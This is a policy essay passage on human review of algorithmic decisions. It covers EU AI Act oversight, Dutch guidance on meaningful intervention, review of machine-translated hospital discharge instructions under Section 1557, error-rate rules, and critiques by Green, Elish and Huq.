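The European Commission has so far given more guidance on which systems count as high-risk than on how to oversee them. It published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a system can count as high-risk under the draft whether or not a person takes part in the decision. An employer in New York or California may avoid a rule by giving a recruiter a real part in the decision, but on this reading an employer in the EU can't. The Act also calls for Commission guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, but the draft does not cover this.

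### Guidance on meaningful intervention

Until late 2027, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU rule on human review in credit and hiring, and regulators have tried to explain what makes human involvement in a decision meaningful. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025) drew on scientific research and the few available court rulings. It covered human factors, technology and design, process, and governance (Digital Policy Alert, *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention*, 2025), so an organisation that only trains its reviewers would address a small part of what it covers.

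The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025. Reviewers should consider all relevant factors, not just those the algorithm used, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). A loan officer might meet this standard by asking an applicant about her new job, but not by only rereading the data behind her score. The Polish counsellors would have struggled to meet it because they had no way to record homelessness.

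PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that some organisations that answered the consultation objected that certain algorithms are virtually impossible for a reviewer to follow, and asked what legal force the guidance would have. The objection is more serious than the question, because training and extra time won't help a reviewer whose software gives her nothing to check. The organisation would have to give her independent evidence about the case or stop using that software for such decisions.

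The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's institutions, warned against assuming that reviewers have the authority and the means to override a system. An inspector could easily check both by asking a reviewer to reverse a sample decision and seeing whether the software allows it, how many forms she has to fill in, and whether her manager objects.

### Prescribing a reviewer or an error rate

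All these rules regulate how an organisation reviews outputs. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whose author runs a compliance firm, argues that this is the problem with Article 14, because the article requires a capability but a regulator can see only evidence of procedure, such as a job title or a training certificate, which is a poor guide to capability. A law could instead set a maximum error rate and let organisations decide how to achieve it.

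| | Rule that prescribes a reviewer | Rule that prescribes an error rate |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator must define | Who qualifies, and what counts as a review | What counts as an error, and how many are too many |
| What inspectors need | Staff records, time logs, proof of authority | A random sample of final outputs and an independent judge |
| Who can comply | Anyone who can hire a reviewer | Organisations with enough cases to measure |
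| Likely way to cheat | Approve without reading | Leave difficult cases out of the sample |

A rule that requires human review applies however accurate the machine is. Section 1557 requires the same review for a Spanish sheet, where a translator may introduce as many errors as she corrects, and for a Somali one, where even a reviewed draft may be much worse than a translation from scratch. A rule that set a maximum error rate would let a hospital skip review in Spanish if its program was accurate enough, but would make it hire a translator to produce Somali sheets from scratch. The hospital might also stop providing Somali sheets, unless the law separately required them.

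A limit on the error rate is hard to enforce when there are few sheets to check. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of its sheets are wrong, a hospital needs a random sample of 149 without a single error. A hospital whose true rate is 1% would fail that test almost four times in five, so it would need a much larger sample to pass reliably. A clinic that issues 60 Somali sheets a year could find no errors in them and still be unable to rule out an error rate of nearly 5%.

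The choice of sample can raise measured accuracy even if no one corrects any outputs. When Yorke dropped the questions on which the eight versions disagreed, measured accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although every label stayed the same. The passing threshold matters just as much. One British government framework gives an example in which reviewers must find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. That might be enough for sorting letters by topic, but a hospital could pass with nearly one in five discharge sheets unfit for use.

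The AI Act already contains part of an outcome rule. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. But providers choose the thresholds themselves, and the tests don't measure how accurate decisions are after a person has reviewed the system's output. The inspector general's audit of Medicare Advantage denials came closer to an outcome test, because independent reviewers checked the final decisions. It was published about three years after the denials it covered, which is too slow for software that changes every few months.

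In credit and hiring, error rates would usually be impossible to measure, since nobody learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. A regulator could still require tests with planted errors, because whoever plants an error knows the right answer. For example, the regulator could add someone else's missed payment to a test application, let the software refuse the loan, and see whether the loan officer finds the mistake. The airport results suggest that outsiders should run these tests.

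## What do review mandates cost, and what do they achieve besides catching errors?

Professional translations of discharge sheets usually take days. Martos and colleagues mention turnarounds of 90 to 120 minutes, but only in exceptional circumstances. A patient who is ready to go home is unlikely to wait days for a translation. If no translator is free to review the machine's Spanish version, a hospital that obeys Section 1557 can't give it to her. It can give her the sheet in English, ask an interpreter to explain it aloud, or do both.

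Many patients who prefer another language leave the hospital with instructions in English. *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions* (Austad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 discharges of such patients at one hospital in New England and found that eight had instructions in their preferred language. The researchers sampled equal numbers from five language groups, so 8% isn't the hospital's overall rate. Four of the 20 Spanish speakers had Spanish instructions, compared with one of the 20 Vietnamese speakers and none of the 20 patients in a mixed group that included speakers of Arabic and Somali. *Unveiling the gaps*, a study of emergency department discharges, found that a much higher share, 55%, had instructions in their preferred language, compared with 99% of English speakers.

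The New England discharges date from 2017 to 2022, so the current review rule can't have caused those gaps. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) noted in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* that emergency staff often had no way to request a written translation. A machine can now produce one in seconds, but the rule forbids the hospital to hand it over until a translator has read it, and whatever the patient loses by waiting is a drawback of the rule.

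### A faulty translation now or a good one too late

A perfect sheet doesn't help a patient if it arrives after she has taken the wrong dose. The Seattle error rates give a rough idea of when a faulty sheet that arrives on time would be better. Suppose that a section with a clinically important error does as much harm as a correct section does good, and that a sheet that comes late or in English does no good or harm. The value of 100 translated sections is then the number of correct ones minus the number with clinically important errors.

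| Language | Machine translation, at once | Professional translation, in time | Share of professional translations that must arrive in time for waiting to be as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 86 | 86 | 100% |
| Vietnamese | 18 | 72 | 25% |
| Chinese | −4 | 60 | Any |
| Somali | −84 | 74 | Any |

For Spanish, any wait for a professional translation is a loss. For Vietnamese, waiting is better if more than a quarter of the professional translations arrive in time. For Chinese and Somali, machine-translated sheets do more harm than no sheet, so even a small chance of a good translation is worth waiting for.

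The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If an error does twice as much harm as a correct section does good, the machine's Vietnamese score falls from 18 to −23. An English sheet also has some value if a relative can read it. A newer program would probably score better than the one in Seattle, which could change the result for Chinese.

Even so, the calculation supports the main argument against dropping the review, which is that the harm would fall on speakers of the languages that machines translate worst. In New England, Spanish speakers were also the most likely to get instructions in their own language. A Somali speaker is thus more likely than a Spanish speaker to get no translated sheet when review is required, and more likely to get a dangerous one if the requirement is dropped.

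A London trial measured part of what patients lose when their consent form is in English. In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026) recruited healthy volunteers who spoke Bengali or the related language Sylheti and preferred not to receive medical information in English. Each volunteer imagined helping a relative with myeloma, a blood cancer, and had a simulated consultation with a doctor and a professional interpreter. Of those who also received a bilingual consent form, 60% understood that the treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 35% of those who received an English form. An interpreter's explanation therefore doesn't fully replace a text the patient can read. But the bilingual form was professionally translated, and a faulty translation might have helped less.

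In an earlier part of the trial, the volunteers read a booklet about myeloma that either a professional or Google Translate had translated into Bengali. The machine translation contained 11 errors that changed the meaning, and the professional one contained one. In one place in the machine translation, a description of what the medicine would do became an instruction to patients to kill as many myeloma cells as possible. Yet about 16% of those who read the machine translation understood the aim of treatment, compared with 15% of those who read the professional one. This doesn't show that the errors were harmless, because few readers understood either version and a trial with 121 readers could have missed a large difference. No group read the booklet in English, so the trial also can't show whether the machine translation was better than no translation.

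Withholding a machine translation doesn't stop patients from making their own. The Spanish-speaking caregivers in *Understanding language barriers within patient portals* ran medical records through translation software or asked their children to translate them. All 20 wanted the portal to translate automatically, but few of them can have known how often the translations would be wrong.

### Who wants to keep the review?

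Clinicians who study machine translation mostly want to keep human review but use it less rigidly. Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, argue that hospitals should start with the languages and documents that machines translate well, then expand. They want HHS to revise the Section 1557 rule to set acceptable error rates and state when machine translation may be used without human review. Wu and colleagues found no harmful errors from ChatGPT-4 in their small test but still call for human supervision, because even infrequent mistakes in medication instructions can be dangerous. *Evaluating LingualAI* suggests that AI could help with spoken language when interpreters are unavailable or delayed.

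Lopez and colleagues also suggest occasionally asking translators to justify leaving a sentence unedited. In the Polish system, by contrast, counsellors had to justify only their disagreements with the program. Asking translators to justify unedited sentences might keep them alert, but in Spanish, where most sentences are already right, it could also encourage needless changes.

Hospitals may struggle to find reviewers regardless of what the rule requires. A director at New York's Mount Sinai Health System told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that finding qualified interpreters for Quechua, Fulani or Uzbek could be "extraordinarily challenging". Qualified translators in those languages are probably at least as hard to find.

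Translators and language companies support human review and have a financial interest in it, because a mandate guarantees them work. The American Alliance of Professional Translators and Interpreters asked the Commission for ethical standards that include human oversight of AI. Bill Rivers, a language access expert, testified that AI interpreting introduces random errors and adds things the speaker never said. He is also an advocacy consultant to ALC, a language companies' trade association that applauded the Commission's report. Interpreters Unlimited, an interpreting company, advertises that it helped shape the report's advice on AI.

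Their interest is a reason to check their claims rather than dismiss them. Researchers who don't sell translation have also found invented text in machine translations, and the Seattle study supports the warning about less common languages. But the industry has little reason to point out that reviewing Spanish translations may add nothing.

In *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights found that translation technology had become more accurate and cheaper, but that its accuracy varied widely between languages. The Commission recommended using it with quality controls such as human reviewers, and having even human translations checked by another translator or by people who know the intended readers. The commissioners approved the report unanimously and across party lines, according to the press release, *USCCR Releases Report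 on Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026).

Some of the evidence behind these findings is old. The Commission's accuracy rates for Google Translate, 94% in Spanish and 55% in Armenian, come from the 2021 study by Taira and colleagues. Its recommendations address waiting times for telephone interpreters but not the time that review adds. Baltimore's office for immigrant affairs came closer to stating the dilemma when it told the Commission that AI had made translation faster and cheaper, but that staff had difficulty verifying the results. HHS did not answer the Commission's questions or provide the documents it requested.

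*Language Access in California Courts* (Language Access Advocates, 2026), a letter from civil rights and legal aid groups, contains examples of both kinds of harm. It describes a translation program that turned "DUI" (drunk driving) into "IUD" (a contraceptive device). It also describes how court staff in Yuba County gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence restraining order forms in English and told her to use Google Translate. The advocates want qualified people to review machine translations. That would have prevented the DUI error, but it would have helped the Dari speaker only if the court had also been required to translate the forms.

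### Green's two objections

Green makes a broader case against human-review mandates. He first objects that people generally can't do what these laws expect of them. Organisations adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. Reviewers also start to give more weight to whatever the algorithm measures, often without noticing.

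The second objection is that if review doesn't work, requiring it makes a bad system look safe. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to consult it as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of warnings. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular. There is no point in using a score that isn't allowed to change the sentence, and if it does change sentences, the court's doubts about accuracy apply in full.

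The reasoning is less circular than Green suggests, because appeal courts often uphold a decision when the disputed evidence made no difference to it. A score could make no difference in Loomis and still matter in other cases. Green's stronger criticism is that the court relied on judges' discretion without evidence that judges use it well. He cites several studies in which judges overrode risk scores in harsher or racially biased ways.

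Green also argues that review lets an agency defend a system in two incompatible ways. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for sorting jobseekers as objective and precise. When critics pointed out the algorithm's limits, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would check.

His first objection is too general, given the evidence from translation and trade credit. Reviewers of a bad Somali draft remove many more errors than they add, and suppliers who knew their customers improved on a credit model. He supports his second objection with telling examples, but has no count of how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if they had been unable to promise human review. Part of that objection would hold even if reviewers were excellent. An officer who catches every false match makes a face recognition system more accurate, but people could still object that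 the police shouldn't be scanning those faces at all.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system often takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that the system had sent a valve the signal to close, but not whether the valve had closed. It stuck open, the operators misread the situation, and they received much of the blame.

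Green cites Elish and gives a more recent example. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a face recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet by the chief's account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies mainly responsible, because they chose to use the system in a largely Black city despite its known poor accuracy on Black faces.

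A hospital translator who has to review 80 sheets a day is in a similar position. If she misses a tenfold overdose, the file may show her name and when she approved the sheet, but not who set the quota or bought the software.

How far the blame shifts depends on whom the law makes responsible. Section 1557 puts the duty on the hospital, which could lose its federal funding, whereas the Texas law on medical AI puts it on the practitioner, who could lose her licence. The Texas law gives a doctor a stronger reason to read carefully. But if her employer allows her two minutes per record, the law also punishes the person with the least control over the problem.

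Review can also make a company easier to hold accountable. Promises of human review helped the patients who sued Cigna and UnitedHealth, and Uber lost where it couldn't show what its reviewers had done. Having a human reviewer protects a company less when it has to prove that the review was real.

### Would institutional oversight work better?

Green's alternative moves the main decision from the reviewer to the institution. Before a government agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify in writing that the algorithm is suitable at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as face recognition by the police. For the rest, the answer depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision needs human discretion:

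| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted people to oversee an algorithm would have to show that they can. Developers would test the oversight with lay people and then with the staff who would use the algorithm, and the agency would keep monitoring the results. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green models this approval on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

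This would directly address the blame problem, because the head of the agency would have to defend the choice of system. It would also allow different rules for different languages. A Spanish translation program that had passed its tests could be used with little human review, while professionals would translate Somali sheets until someone showed that a machine draft helped.

But council members can approve a report without reading it closely, just as a translator can approve a sheet. They may also be worse at judging a test of translation software than a translator is at judging a sentence. Public comment doesn't guarantee a precise rule either. HHS took comments on the Section 1557 review duty and still didn't define "review".

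The evidence would also go out of date. An agency could spend a year testing a program and seeking approval, only for the developer to replace it a month later. Experiments on volunteers would have the limits described earlier. And where evidence is lacking, Green would usually default to human work without the machine, so a Somali patient would again have to wait for a translator.

Green's proposal is still an improvement in one respect, because it requires someone to test the reviewers before relying on them, which none of the laws he surveyed did. But he wrote it for governments. Private hospitals, insurers and employers have no council to approve their software, so a regulator would have to do that.

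### Reasons for review other than catching errors

A reviewer who catches few errors may still be useful. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles that a person may serve in an automated process. Besides correcting errors, a person may take over in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those affected, bear responsibility, slow the process down, help people deal with the system, or be there mainly to show that a human took part or to preserve jobs. They argue that lawmakers often require a human without deciding which role they want filled, although each role needs a different person and different working conditions.

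Slowing the process helps the person affected only if the machine is about to do something she doesn't want. As described earlier, a slower review would probably lead Cigna to pay many small claims. But slower review of a translated discharge sheet delays information the patient needs. These effects don't depend on whether the doctors or translators catch any errors.

Dignity also matters more in some cases than in others. A driver accused of fraud or a borrower refused a loan can reasonably want a person to hear her side before the decision stands. Rules make no allowance for circumstances that nobody foresaw, and Green agrees that decisions with an ethical side need human judgement. But a translator who checks a sheet never meets or hears from the patient. Interpreters Unlimited says that language access is about "human dignity", by which it means that people should understand what is happening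 to them. A correct machine translation would do that as well as a human one.

A hearing requires a reviewer who listens and can change the outcome. The Uber employee who interviewed a driver in person at least gave him a chance to explain. A Cigna doctor who signed denials in batches didn't hear from anyone, so that kind of review can't be defended on grounds of dignity. Reviewers also need authority to be answerable for a decision. If a loan officer isn't allowed to depart from the score, making her responsible for the refusal only means she takes the blame for a decision she couldn't change.

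The law professor Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he argues that human decisions are often no more accurate or easier to explain than a machine's, and that people would gain more from a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. Such a right would make organisations fix the system for everybody, including the many people who never ask for a review.

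A model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about one person for a reason that isn't in its data. If a stranger's missed payment has ended up in a borrower's file, better calibration won't remove it, and she needs someone to look at her evidence. Cases like this support a right to contest a decision before a reviewer who has the power to correct it, more than a general right to have people make decisions in the first place.

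### Does review make decisions feel fairer?

Green cites research in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. These opinions depend on the task. In an online experiment by Min Kyung Lee (2018), people thought an algorithm was about as fair as a manager at scheduling shifts, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff.

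A human reviewer doesn't always make a decision seem fairer, and other changes to the process can. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked people to rate imaginary legal proceedings. Participants considered human judges fairer than AI judges, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and produced decisions that were easier to interpret. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several ways for social media users to appeal against content moderation. None made the decisions seem fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal. Both studies used invented or simulated cases, and people who have just been refused a real loan may feel differently.

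None of the experiments varied how carefully the human reviewer read the case. This matters because people usually learn only that a review took place. A patient told that a doctor reviewed an AI-drafted message has the same reason to trust it whether the doctor spent five minutes on it or none. If the statement reassures her, she may be less likely to question a wrong dose, so a nominal review could leave her worse off than a label saying that only a machine wrote the message.

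Organisations could give people a better basis for judging the review. A refusal letter could state what the reviewer read, whether she had the power to reverse the decision, and how she assessed the applicant's own account.
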